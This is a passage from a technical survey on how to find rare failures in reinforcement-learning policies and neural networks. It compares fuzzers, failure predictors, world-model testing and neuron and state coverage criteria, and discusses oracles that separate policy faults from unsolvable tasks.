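Vardhan and Sztipanovits therefore added a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the recorded failures as a few bell-shaped clusters and generates new conditions from them. Unlike the predictor, it can take in examples from an expert and update after each new failure. Alternating between the two methods reduced the averages to 3 and 5 runs. The mixture model alone needed 4 runs in the second scenario but 3,991 in the first. They suggest that a mixture model does poorly when the failures in the training log are far from the real ones.

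### Fuzzing guided by reward and novelty

A tester without a training log can use the results of the test runs instead. The reward is the score an agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. Failures usually lower this total, so a run with a low total may be close to a failure.

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to fuzzing, a form of testing that mutates inputs at random. It keeps a pool of starting states. For each state $s_i$, it runs the agent a second time from a slightly altered state and records the difference in total reward, $e_i$, as the state's sensitivity. It then picks a state with probability

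$$\frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j},$$

mutates it and runs the agent. The mutated state joins the pool if it earned less reward than the original or if the run was unusual. To measure how unusual a run is, MDPFuzz estimates the density of the states $s_0, \ldots, s_{M-1}$ that the agent passed through:

$$p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

A low value means earlier runs rarely contained such states or steps between states. Two Gaussian mixture models, updated during the search, provide the densities $p$.

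Pang and colleagues reported finding more failures with this preference for novelty than with reward alone. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked the claim and found serious errors in the original program. In one task, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed as the agent acted, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. In another task, one mutation in five changed nothing.

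Researchers rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and extended the comparison from four tasks to seven. In most cases, a version without the novelty measure did better than the full one. They tried various parameter settings, so a poor choice of parameters does not explain the result. They concluded that the novelty measure does not lead to more failures. The rewritten fuzzer could still find failures, but the evidence for the novelty measure, which was MDPFuzz's distinguishing feature, is weak.

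### Genetic search with a failure predictor

A policy can also fail while earning a high reward. If the reward depends on arrival time, a car that ignores a stop sign can score better than one that stops, because it arrives sooner. This example comes from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a tool called STARLA. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and mutates its best candidates. Each candidate is a whole episode, meaning a sequence of states and actions.

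STARLA gives priority to episodes with a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or uncertain decisions. It trains the failure predictor on random runs and on episodes from the agent's training log, sampling later episodes more often because they are closer to the final agent's behaviour. It measures uncertainty by averaging, over the episode, the difference between the probabilities of the chosen action and the second most likely one. If the difference is small, a slight change in the situation may lead to another action.

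The braking policy's decision is closest at $y = 0$, which occurs at $g = 0.1$ and near $g = 0.9945$. The first point is an ordinary boundary where braking is not required, and the failure begins at the second. The uncertainty score does not distinguish between them, and random inputs are far more likely to lie near the first.

STARLA groups states that the agent evaluates similarly, because the predictor would have little to learn from if every state were unique. The network estimates the future reward for each available action, and two states belong to the same group if their estimates for each action fall into the same interval. With intervals of width 1, a state with estimates 4.2 and 1.7 is in the same group as one with estimates 4.9 and 1.1. STARLA also uses the groups to join the beginning of one episode to the end of another that passes through the same group. The agent may not continue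 that way, so Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode executable only if the agent, started in the same state, chooses every action in it.

In tests on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing did with the same number of episodes.

INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, is closer to Uesato and colleagues' method. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes INDAGO as using the training log to learn which starting conditions lead to failure, then searching for conditions that maximise the predicted probability of failure. The search either mutates recorded failures with a genetic algorithm or changes them step by step along the predictor's gradient. The $n$-fold limit does not apply because the search doesn't depend on random draws. However, the search starts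 from failures the tester already knows about and may return to them.

### When the reward gives no direction

As an agent improves, its reward becomes less useful for finding where it might fail. In the pole-balancing task, the agent earns one point per step and the test ends after 500 steps, so every successful run scores exactly 500, even if it came close to failing. Almost every state in MDPFuzz's pool therefore has a sensitivity of zero. If all of them do, the formula for choosing a state divides zero by zero.

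Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the consequences on four well-trained agents. Besides MDPFuzz, they tested CureFuzz, a fuzzer guided by reward and by curiosity, a learned measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. They compared both with random testing and with their own method, Prior Random Testing. The last four columns give the average number of tests up to the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

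| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 525 |

On Cart Pole, where successful runs all score the same, both fuzzers did far worse than random testing. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, some harmless starts earned low rewards and could mislead the search. On Mountain Car, the valley problem, rewards fall gradually towards the failures, which suits MDPFuzz. Reward guidance therefore still works on a well-trained agent if some of its successes earn noticeably lower rewards than others and lie next to the failures.

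MDPFuzz's count of 96 tests on Mountain Car apparently leaves out the 2,000 successful runs that Lin and colleagues gave both fuzzers to start from. A tester who ran 2,000 random tests would on average already have found one failure, at a rate of 56 in 100,000. The novelty measure was also too slow for the humanoid, whose starting condition consists of 47 numbers. It took about 553 seconds per test, so preparing the 2,000 runs would have taken more than 12 days, and Lin and colleagues therefore turned it off.

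### Starting with the hardest cases

Prior Random Testing relies on the tester to state in advance which conditions make the task hard. It uses neither rewards nor a training log. A pole is harder to balance if it starts far from upright, a lander is harder to control after a strong initial push, and the underpowered car has the most trouble when it starts at the bottom of the valley with no speed. The method tests such conditions first and spreads the remaining tests evenly over the permitted range.

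When there is only one number to choose, the method places each new test as far as possible from all earlier ones. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from its neighbours, but the end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away from the nearest test, so the next test goes there. This rule favours the ends of the range. If the hardest case is in the middle, the method rearranges the range so that tests planned for the ends move to the middle. Finding the farthest point is difficult with many numbers, so the method chooses them one at a time, looking for the widest gap among earlier tests that are similar in the numbers already chosen. It also adds some randomness so that the tests don't land on exactly the predicted points.

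A tester would expect the braking policy's hardest case to be driving at top speed with an obstacle directly ahead. The policy does fail there, so the method should find the failure within a few dozen tests, without data on earlier failures.

Lin and colleagues report that their method needed over 50% fewer tests than random testing to find a failure on all four tasks. The average savings range from 58% on the humanoid to 87% on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The humanoid figure depends on an unlucky baseline. Random testing averaged 1,261 tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions, while a failure rate of 112 in 100,000 implies about 893. Measured against the expected number of random tests, the saving is 41% on the humanoid and at least 75% on the other three tasks.

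The prior knowledge doesn't have to be exact. On Mountain Car, the failures lay somewhat to the right of the predicted spot, but the method still needed far fewer tests than random sampling. Lin and colleagues also examined agents trained with eight different algorithms on the three smaller tasks. Failures clustered in the expected regions regardless of the algorithm, but isolated failures also appeared elsewhere. The method can find those only by spreading its tests evenly, which gives it little advantage over random testing. Knowledge of the task helps find failures in situations that are hard for almost any agent, but some rare failures are specific to one network and occur in situations that don't seem hard.

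### Running the test inside a learned model

The earlier predictors learn only from how each episode in the training log began and whether it failed. Xu and colleagues' tool, DreamTest, also uses every observation, action and reward in between to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. Given a new starting condition, the world model produces a whole imagined episode, including the agent's actions, without the simulator.

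The model generates $K$ such episodes per condition, which differ because some of its internal values are random. At each step $t$ of episode $k$, it estimates the probability $q_{k,t}$ that the episode ends there and the probability $y_{k,t}$ that this ending is a failure. The score of the condition $c$ is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_t q_{k,t}\, y_{k,t}.$$

If an imagined car has a 0.3 probability of leaving the road early, and that ending has a 0.9 probability of being a failure, this contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the score. The other 0.7 of the time, the car reaches the end of the test, where the failure probability is 0.1. This adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, for a total score of 0.34. The tool then runs the highest-scoring conditions in the real simulator.

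Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid upright, and drive a car called DonkeyCar from camera images. Each method could propose 50 conditions per run, and they repeated every run ten times. They combined DreamTest and several other predictors, including INDAGO's, with simple ranking, a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based search. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best combinations, each using ten predictors together:

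| Task | Share of logged conditions on which the final agent fails | Best with DreamTest | Best with another predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference on the humanoid is not statistically significant. The imagined episodes mattered most for driving. When Xu and colleagues kept the same trained model but predicted failure directly from the starting condition, its ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.393 to 0.177. The score hardly changed on the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

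Random testing found fewer than one new failure per 50 runs on both car tasks. This is puzzling for DonkeyCar, since a 12.8% failure rate would produce about six failures in 50 runs. The random tests may have used easier roads than those in the log. If so, DreamTest's advantage over random testing on roads like the logged ones would be about twofold, far smaller than in the reported results.

These failures are also common enough for random testing to find. Even in the parking task, a random search would need only about 70 runs to find one. DreamTest's results matter when each run is expensive, as with a physical robot. They do not show that a world model can match Uesato and colleagues' predictor, which found a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

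### Old labels and old failures

Xu and colleagues identified two problems in how earlier studies had evaluated failure predictors. The first is that those studies treated the outcomes recorded in training logs as correct, even though the final agent may behave differently than it did during training. When Xu and colleagues repeated the logged conditions with the final agents, 2% of the outcomes changed in the parking task, 8% in the humanoid task and 10% in DonkeyCar.

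The effect on failures is larger than these percentages, because most logged episodes were successes. In the parking task, they repeated roughly 118 recorded failures, and 71 succeeded the second time. A predictor that matched the log perfectly would therefore have wrongly predicted failure for most of these repeats.

Further training explains only part of these changes. If the agents had simply improved, few successes should have become failures. On the humanoid, 439 failures became successes but 406 successes became failures, and on DonkeyCar most changes were for the worse. Xu and colleagues note that outcomes can vary between runs and that labels from a single run are noisy. A tester should therefore repeat a condition several times before calling it safe or unsafe.

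The second problem is that a search starting from recorded failures can return those same failures and count them as discoveries. With DreamTest's own predictor, the genetic algorithm found an average of 36.8 failures per 50 tests on DonkeyCar, but 33 were exact copies of conditions in the log. Simple ranking found fewer failures in total, but an average of 12.2 were new. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate predictor kept the genetic search close to the known failures, while less accurate predictors let it move farther from them.

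They count a failure as new if its starting condition, rounded to four decimals, differs from that of every recorded failure in at least one number. A road with a slightly different bend therefore counts as a new failure even if the car crashes in the same way, so they also grouped failures by the course of the run. In the groupings they used for comparison, the 3.8 new failures from the genetic search covered about one group per run, and the 12.2 from ranking covered nearly five. DreamTest usually covered more groups than the other predictors, though not with the genetic search on DonkeyCar.

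### What the runs could hand to a solver

None of these tools passes its results to a solver, but a failure or near miss that they find could serve as a solver's seed input. The tester would take the state in which the agent made its mistake, record the network's activation pattern there, and solve for other inputs on which the network makes the same mistake.

A predictor can also narrow the region that the solver has to examine. Suppose guided runs suggest that the braking policy is least reliable above $g = 0.9$. When the solver considered all inputs from $g = 0.5$ upwards, its relaxed problem had a spurious counterexample at $g \approx 0.633$. If it considers only inputs above $g = 0.9$, the nearest spurious counterexample is at $g \approx 0.942$, much closer to the real failure at 0.9945.

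The predictor has no examples to learn from when a failure is unlike any in the log. Even moderately unfamiliar conditions reduce its accuracy. On logged parking conditions, using the final agent's outcomes, DreamTest ranked a failing condition above a passing one about 82% of the time. This fell to 63% when the car had to park in a slot that never appeared as a goal in the log. Guessing would give 50%.

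DreamTest can also miss failures that only the network has, because its imagined episodes use a copy of the agent's behaviour learned from the log rather than the actual policy. VIPER's decision tree has the same limitation.

The network, by contrast, contains the weights of all its neurons, including those that no run has switched on. A tester could list the neurons that stayed off throughout the log and use their constraints to calculate how much each could change the output. In the braking policy, $h_2$ can reach at most 0.01, but its weight of 200 turns this into a change of 2 in $y$, twice the largest contribution of $h_1$, so $h_2$ would be at the top of the list. The solver could then compute an input that switches $h_2$ on and makes the policy fail, and the tester could use the simulator to look for a run that reaches that input.

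## Does higher coverage mean that more failures are found?

Two tests can reach full neuron coverage of the braking policy, for instance one at $g = 0.6$ and one at $g = 0.992$, where the rarely active neuron $h_2$ is on. The policy brakes in both tests, so they miss the failure that begins at $g \approx 0.9945$.

Switching on the rare neuron still brought the search close to the failure. The value of $g$ would have to rise by 0.3945 from the seed to reach it, but by only 0.0025 from the second test. About one in 65,000 of all inputs fails, but 31% of those that switch on $h_2$ do. This helps only if the tester continues after reaching 100% coverage. Drawing more inputs that switch on $h_2$ would then take about three tries on average to find a failure, and gradient descent would also work from there.

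Code coverage works best if inputs that exercise the same part of a program behave alike, because one test can then represent the rest. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls this the homogeneity assumption and argues that adversarial examples break it. The assumption holds for the crashing path in the function `h`, where every input crashes, but not for the braking policy, where 69% of the inputs with both neurons on pass and 31% fail. The paper adds that neuron coverage does not fully exercise the logic hidden in a network, and that more diverse inputs do not always raise coverage.

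### Why early results looked good

A network executes nearly the same lines of code on every input, so a few tests cover almost all of its code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) showed that neurons are harder to cover. It counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded 0.75 on at least one test. On three classifiers of handwritten digits, all 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. The paper concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of testing much better than code coverage does. However, code coverage is a weak baseline, and the result does not establish that activating the remaining neurons would reveal more failures.

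In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) added adversarial examples from four attack methods to ordinary test images, and coverage rose for most of their criteria. This is evidence that adversarial examples produce unusual activity inside a network. Testers need evidence of the converse, that searching for unusual activity finds failures. Guo and colleagues list nine works that evaluate a criterion by adding failing inputs to a test suite and measuring how coverage changes.

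Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, explain why such results can be misleading. Fine-grained criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into a huge number of small parts. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these parts, while the available natural images occupied very few of them. A search for adversarial examples will therefore reach new parts as it finds failures, even if coverage does not help to find them. Li and colleagues attribute the earlier successes mostly to this search. According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues' experiments on natural images showed no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of misclassification. The paper is short, and Li and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

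### Raising coverage on purpose

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment on neuron coverage as a goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues started from two standard attacks that use gradients to alter an image until the network errs. They added to the attacks' objective a term that penalises uneven activity within a layer, which pushes inactive neurons to switch on. They varied the term's weight, the layers it applied to and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. Six of the eight networks they used classify digits or small photographs, and the other two steer a car.

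They then correlated coverage with three properties of the suites. Defect detection is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Naturalness measures how closely the images resemble real ones. Output impartiality measures how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes. If $p_c$ is the share of predictions for class $c$ and $|C|$ the number of classes, it equals

$$-\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

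The value is 1 if the network predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. If a suite for ten digits produces only threes and eights, in equal numbers, the value is 0.30.

Each property gave 64 results:

| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 | 29 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 19 |
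| Output impartiality | 3 | 21 | 40 |

Higher coverage was more often accompanied by fewer successful attacks than by many more. Impartiality plausibly fell because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes.

The experiment's design may explain part of the negative correlation between coverage and defects. The optimiser has two goals but can make only one small change to the image, and whatever part of that change goes to switching on neurons is not available for changing the prediction. The experiment is good evidence against adding coverage to an attack that already works, but weaker evidence about failures like the one in the braking policy, where the gradient leads away from the failure and the attack would not work. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not consider neuron coverage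 useless. They warn against using it as the objective for generating tests.

The score also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. In one of their illustrations, a single input covers 67% of a small network with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Before applying the threshold, they rescale each layer's outputs so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If a tester does this separately for each input of the braking policy, $h_2$ is always the smaller of the two values and becomes 0 even when it is on. Coverage could then never exceed 50%, and the tester could not use a list of unmet requirements to tell $h_2$ from a neuron that never switches on.

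### Comparing suites of equal size

The size of a test suite can make coverage look useful when it isn't. If 1% of inputs fail, a suite of 1,000 tests contains about ten failures and a suite of 100 contains about one. The larger suite will usually cover more neurons too, even if those neurons are unrelated to the failures.

Guo and colleagues describe several studies that avoid this by keeping the suite size fixed and varying the share of failing inputs. In one, by Yan and colleagues (2024), criteria based on neuron outputs were not correlated with the share of adversarial examples, but surprise coverage was. To calculate it, a tester measures how much each test's neuron outputs differ from those for the training data, expressed as one number, and divides the range of this number into equal intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one test, so a suite scores well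 if its inputs range from familiar to very unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues, also in 2024, found surprise coverage more indicative of natural errors than the neuron-based criteria. When they ordered tests by how much each added to coverage, one version of surprise coverage revealed errors earlier than both the neuron-based criteria and measures of the network's uncertainty. In two earlier comparisons, uncertainty had done better than coverage. Uncertainty is also easier to measure, because a tester can read it from the network's output, but it would miss an input on which the network is confidently wrong.

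Surprise coverage did less well in a 2020 study by Jahangirova and Tonella, which found that mutation testing was more sensitive to the share of failing inputs than either surprise or neuron coverage. In mutation testing, the tester makes small changes to a network or its training and checks how many of the changed networks a test suite can distinguish from the original.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used a different oracle. They altered inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output, and counted how often the network violated the expected relation. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations did not hold when the researchers changed the size of the test suite, the kind of alteration or the dataset. A tester therefore can't assume that a criterion that worked on one network will work on another.

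### Do finer criteria solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that "on" and "off" are too crude. Ma and colleagues observed that the outputs of different neurons are distributed very differently, so a single threshold cannot suit them all. Their $k$-multisection coverage takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data and divides it into $k$ equal sections. If $N$ is the number of neurons, the score is

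$$\frac{\text{number of sections that some test reaches}}{kN}.$$

On the braking policy, this can work well. Suppose the training data extend up to $g = 1$, so that the output of $h_2$ ranges from 0 to 0.01. With only two sections, the upper one contains the outputs from 0.005 to 0.01, which occur at $g = 0.995$ and above. Every input there is a failure, so full coverage guarantees that the tester finds one.

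But this result depends on the training data. If the training inputs stop at $g = 0.9$, $h_2$ outputs zero on all of them, so it has no range to divide, and the tester can reach full coverage of $h_1$ without going above 0.9. A training set of 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs has a 61% chance of containing none that switches on $h_2$. Boundary coverage would still require a test on which $h_2$ exceeds its training range, but any positive value would satisfy this, so the solver would again stop at the harmless edge.

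Other criteria measure how the neurons in a layer vary together. Yuan and colleagues introduced NeuraL Coverage (NLC) in 2023, which uses a layer's covariance matrix. This matrix contains the variance of each neuron's output over the test suite and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how their outputs rise and fall together. NLC has no threshold to choose, and it performed strongly in its designers' experiments.

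In the two tests of the braking policy, $h_1$ has values of 0.6 and 0.992, with a variance of 0.038, and $h_2$ has values of 0 and 0.002, with a variance of 0.000001. $h_2$ would add almost nothing to a score that sums these variances, although its output weight of 200 makes it decisive. The tester could correct for this by weighting each neuron by its possible effect on the output, but that effect is hard to calculate in a deep network.

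Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, raise the more basic objection that NLC violates two principles of coverage. Adding a test should never lower the score (monotonicity), and the score should not depend on the order of the tests. The variance of $h_1$ shows how both can fail. Adding a third test at $g = 0.796$, halfway between the other two, lowers it from 0.038 to 0.026. A tool could ignore any test that lowers the variance, but then the order would matter. If the middle test came second, the tool would keep it and the final score would be 0.026. If it came last, the tool would ignore it and report 0.038.

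Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC. Judging a criterion requires knowing which of two test suites should score higher, and Kim and colleagues see the ranking that the 2023 study assumed to be correct as a threat to validity. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing criterion, but this does not weaken the point about monotonicity, which anyone can check on a small example.

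Newer criteria are designed to track the neurons that matter to a decision. Shi, Yin and Shi (2025), in *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, link such neurons from layer to layer. According to Guo and colleagues, the method records how often each link occurs and measures how much these frequencies differ between the tests and the training data. Like the rankings by influence, it identifies important neurons from ordinary data, so it could miss $h_2$.

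### Coverage as a guide

A measure that makes a poor final score could still be useful for guiding the search, as it was in the braking policy. The best evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022), which compared coverage-driven generators with gradient-based attacks. The attacks found more errors, and raising coverage did not improve the networks. But retraining a network on inputs from one kind of generator did not remove the errors found by the other. The two methods therefore seem to find different failures, so a tester with enough time could use both.

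Coverage may not cause that difference, because the generators also alter images in different ways. A network that is robust to tiny changes to many pixels may still fail on a blurred or rotated image. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running the same generator twice with the same seeds, alterations and budget, but with the coverage feedback switched off in one run. Of the works on test generation that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 36 count the failing inputs or report their share, and eight examine the effect of coverage guidance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the actual contribution of this guidance has not been explored enough.

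Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication of MDPFuzz comes close to this experiment for policies, because it compared the fuzzer with and without its novelty measure, which is a form of coverage guidance. The fuzzer mostly did better without the measure.

Most of the image studies also concern failures that are easy to find. Adversarial examples lie near almost every image, so a gradient attack can find them without coverage. A test closer to the problem of rare failures would plant failures that gradient attacks miss, as SoundnessBench does, and measure whether flipping rarely active neurons finds them sooner. The braking policy suggests that it could, but in that policy one neuron causes the failure by design. In a trained network, the cause may be a combination of neurons that are each active all the time, and then neuron coverage would not guide the search.

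### Neuron coverage in a policy

There is much less evidence on policies. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers, only one of which tested reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which most policies in simulators learn. In the first study of neuron coverage in such policies, *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on the Mountain Car task. They repeated the training five times, with 1,000 episodes each time, and added 20 test episodes for every training episode in which the car reached the top.

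| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Drop in cumulative coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Successful test episodes | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Network A covered more neurons in training but succeeded less often in testing. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that good coverage does not necessarily mean success at the task.

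These correlations relate coverage to how well an agent performs the task, but a tester wants to know whether a test suite with higher coverage exposes more of the same agent's failures. The negative correlation for network B could even be evidence that it does. The car loses one point per step and gains ten for reaching the top, so a low reward means a slow or failed attempt, and such attempts tended to activate more neurons. But reward and coverage both change while an agent learns, which could by itself produce a correlation, and network A showed practically no correlation.

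In a simulator, neuron coverage also depends on which states the policy can reach. On an approach to a standing obstacle, $g$ never exceeds 0.2, so no run can switch on $h_2$ and coverage stays at 50%. This is sensible because the failure cannot happen on such an approach either. The tester can still use the unmet requirement to identify which neuron to examine with a solver, in case obstacles can appear suddenly.

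FalsifyAI, a 2023 tool for controllers that run continuously, extends neuron coverage to time intervals. According to Guo and colleagues, one of its criteria is the share of neurons that are active at least once in a given window, and another is the share that stay active for a given duration. A test suite could satisfy the first criterion without including any run in which a neuron stays active for long, as one might while a car slowly drifts out of its lane.

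### Covering states and actions

Coverage can also measure the situations a policy meets and the actions it takes, rather than its neurons. This could matter because agents often train on a biased selection of settings, so they can fail in some of them despite high average performance (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*).

Shi, Yin and Zheng (2024), as summarised by Guo and colleagues, provide the most complete set of such criteria. Shi, Yin and Zheng record the range of every state variable and every action during training, and combine these ranges into a space of possible states and actions. State boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the limits of the state space. For the braking policy, the limits are 0 and 1 for both speed and distance. If the tester checks each variable separately, the tests $s = d = 0$ and $s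 = d = 1$ reach all four limits, but in both $g = 0$ and the policy behaves correctly. The failure is at the corner where speed is highest and distance lowest, so a tester who tried all four combinations of the limits would find it.

Multi-section state coverage divides the state space into equal parts. With $K$ sections for each of $n$ variables, the score is

$$\frac{\text{number of cells that contain a test}}{K^n}.$$

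Dividing each of the braking policy's two variables into ten sections gives 100 cells. All the failing inputs lie in one corner cell, but they fill so little of it that only about one in 650 random tests there finds a failure. Full coverage is guaranteed to include a failure only if the cells are so small that every input in the corner cell fails. This takes 362 sections per variable, or about 131,000 cells with one test each. Random testing finds a failure after 65,000 tests on average.

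The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten sections per variable, the four variables of the pole-balancing task give 10,000 cells, and the 30 inputs of Aurora, the policy that controls internet traffic, give $10^{30}$. Shi, Yin and Zheng therefore also define a version that considers only single variables, pairs or somewhat larger groups. Aurora has 435 pairs of inputs, which give 43,500 cells at 100 cells per pair. Each test covers 435 of these cells, one for each pair. However, full coverage of the pairs may miss a failure that requires three inputs to take particular values together.

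The same approach works for actions. If a policy outputs a steering angle, boundary coverage measures whether the tests produce the sharpest turns seen in training, and multi-section coverage measures how much of the range between those turns they cover. The braking policy has just two actions. Tests at $g = 0$ and $g = 0.6$ cover both, and both tests pass.

State-action coverage counts combinations of a state and an action. With 100 cells and two actions, the braking policy has 200 combinations, and one of them, "corner cell, no braking", is the failure. Many of the others never occur, because the policy chooses the same action throughout most cells. Both actions occur in the nine cells that contain the ordinary boundary at $g = 0.1$, where both are correct, and in the corner cell because of the fault. The other 90 cells have only one action each, so the highest possible score is 110 out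 of 200, or 55%. A suite that covers every combination that occurs except the failure scores 54.5%, and you can't tell from the score that the missing combination is the failure.

Shi, Yin and Zheng found that coverage correlated negatively with reward, as it did in Trujillo and colleagues' network B. They then selected sequences of states that raised coverage and used the sequences' rewards to judge how well the selection detected errors. This links the criteria to poor performance, but a low reward is an unreliable sign of failure, as in the example of the car that ignores stop signs.

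Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduces each state to two numbers, lays a grid over them and measures how much of the grid the visited states occupy. Dividing each number's range into ten sections gives 100 cells, however many variables the state has. But states that differ in an important variable may end up in the same cell. Kusari also considers how close the visited states come to a state that ends the episode (a terminal state), such as a collision or a fallen pole. The experiments, on pole balancing and highway driving, measure reward but not the number of failures found.

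Testing states close to a terminal state directs tests towards possible harm, which neuron coverage does not do, but it can favour states where the policy's decision no longer matters. At top speed, the braking vehicle's decision matters only between 0.49 and 0.59 from the obstacle. A tester who scored states only by their distance from a collision would give those states a lower priority than closer ones, where it is already too late to brake.

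## How is success measured, and what does finding nothing show?

If an obstacle appears 0.005 ahead of the braking vehicle at top speed, the vehicle hits it whatever the policy does. Some oracles count this as a failure of the policy and others don't, so two studies can report very different numbers of failures for the same behaviour.

The loosest oracle counts any change of label as a failure, as Hong and colleagues did in their study of transformers. It needs no written requirement, but it is valid only if the correct answer stays the same when the input changes, which is often false for a policy. The braking policy, for example, changes its decision at $g = 0.1$, where both decisions are acceptable.

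A written requirement such as "brake whenever $g \geq 0.5$" avoids that false alarm, but it counts the hopeless encounter as a failure because the policy does not brake there. A third kind of oracle checks whether a different policy could have done better in the same situation. It does not count the hopeless encounter as a failure, but the tester needs evidence about what other policies could have achieved.

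### Separating faults from impossible tasks

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gets this evidence from a planner, a program that searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task. The paper's tool, AIProbe, generates varied environments and tasks and gives each task to both the planner and the agent. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if only the planner succeeds, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

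In one of Mehta and colleagues' test problems, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. On average, 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks had no solution, and the original agent solved all the others. A tester without a planner would have reported thousands of failures for an agent that had made no mistake. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, the agent failed about 2,138 solvable tasks.

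A working plan proves that a task is solvable, but failing to find one does not prove that the task is unsolvable, because AIProbe stops after 1.5 hours per task and cannot try every action sequence when positions and speeds vary continuously. The planner has an advantage over the agent because it can try actions in the simulator and go back. If a robot has to choose between two identical doors, one of which hides a pit, the planner will find the safe door, but the robot may choose wrongly without any fault in its policy.

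Other trained policies can serve as the comparison instead. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run each test on a set of policies and keep it only if at least one passes. They tried this with 15 policies on four simplified Atari games, counting a game that ended within ten steps as a failure. The policies showed that about 40% to 90% of the generated tests were solvable, depending on the game and the test generator. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible, but a test that all 15 policies fail may still be solvable.

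Multi-Policy Test Case Selection also favors tests that many policies fail. This suits its purpose of building a reusable set of tests for common weaknesses, but it works against finding rare failures. A test that only one of the 15 policies fails has a difficulty score of 1/15, and a similar test that more policies fail will replace it. A tester who wants to examine one particular policy can still use the others as an oracle and ignore the difficulty score.

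In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) also identify the decision that caused the failure. In their terms, a state is safe if some policy can avoid harm from there under every possible outcome of its actions. A safe state is a bug if the tested policy can still come to harm from it. A fault is a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one.

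Under the earlier requirement that forbids contact at a speed above 0.2, a vehicle at top speed must start braking while $d$ is greater than 0.49. If a faulty policy leaves the brakes off at $d$ = 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, all three states are bugs, because braking in any of them would still have prevented the crash. Only the decision at 0.55 is a fault, because it takes the vehicle to 0.45, where no policy can meet the requirement.

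Jain and colleagues find faults by going backwards through a run that ended in harm and searching for a safe alternative from each state. The search took a fraction of a second for most states, and their best general algorithm identified at least one fault in 86% of the runs. The policies were small, with hidden layers of up to 256 neurons, and the tool had a complete description of how each action could change the state.

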